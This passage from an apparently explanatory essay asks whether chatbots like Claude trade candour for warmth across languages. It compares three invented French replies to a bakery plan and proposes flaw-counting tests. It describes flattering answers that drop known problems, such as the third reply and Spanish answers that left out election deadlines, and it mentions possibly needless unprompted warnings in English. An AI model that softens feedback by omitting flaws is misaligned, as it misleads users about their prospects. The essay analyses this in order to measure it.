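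The argument for local tone is weakest where it infers what people want from the language they speak. In its study, Anthropic didn't ask Hindi speakers whether they like the extra warmth. Meta's five-country survey found far more disagreement within countries than between them. A Hindi-speaking accountant may want blunter feedback than a Russian-speaking student. How a user writes, or a direct request to be frank, is better evidence of what that person wants than the language alone.

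The argument for equal candour leaves open how much candour is right. English isn't a neutral standard, because Claude is most cautious in English, and some of the unprompted warnings that English speakers get may be unnecessary. Making every language equally candid could mean changing the English answers too.

### Polite wording or missing information

Both arguments become easier to judge once manner is separated from content. Here are three invented replies to a French owner with the same plan:

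- *Votre prévision de 400 clients par jour n'est pas crédible : les boulangeries voisines en servent 150.* ("Your forecast of 400 customers a day isn't credible: nearby bakeries serve 150.")
- *L'idée est séduisante. Je reverrais toutefois la prévision de 400 clients par jour, car les boulangeries voisines en servent 150.* ("The idea is appealing. I would, however, revise the forecast of 400 customers a day, because nearby bakeries serve 150.")
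- *L'idée est séduisante, et quelques ajustements la rendraient encore plus solide.* ("The idea is appealing, and a few adjustments would make it even stronger.")

The first two replies give the owner the same facts in different tones. Someone who favours local tone can prefer the second for French and the first for Russian, and someone who favours equal candour has little reason to object. Neither should accept the third reply, which leaves out the problem.

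Anthropic's results can't show whether Hindi speakers are getting something like the second reply or the third. The axis from warmth to rigour combines manner, such as polite language and humour, with content, such as correcting details and asking for evidence. An answer can move towards warmth because it adds a compliment or because it drops a correction.

A better test would use the same plan in every language and count how many of its known flaws each answer mentions. Such omissions do occur. Spanish answers about American elections, for example, left out deadlines. Native speakers could then read the answers and estimate the bakery's chances. If Hindi readers are more optimistic than Russian readers even though both answers mention every flaw, the polite wording has not conveyed the same message in a different way, as its defenders say it does.

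Ordinary preference votes wouldn't reveal this failure. A French voter on compar:IA can report which assessment of the bakery plan was more pleasant or seemed more useful, but can't yet know which was more accurate. If voters in some language prefer encouragement, training on their choices will produce more of it, whether or not it helps them. Native speakers are the right people to judge whether a criticism is rude, but they also need a list of the plan's flaws to judge whether it is complete.

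Personal advice is harder, because the right content can depend on where the user lives. Confronting a manager in public may be normal in one workplace and end a career in another, so a chatbot can have good reason to recommend different actions to different users. But a user's language is only a rough clue to their workplace. A French speaker asking how to disagree with a manager could be in Lyon, Montréal or Dakar, and the chatbot can ask where they work if the advice depends on it.
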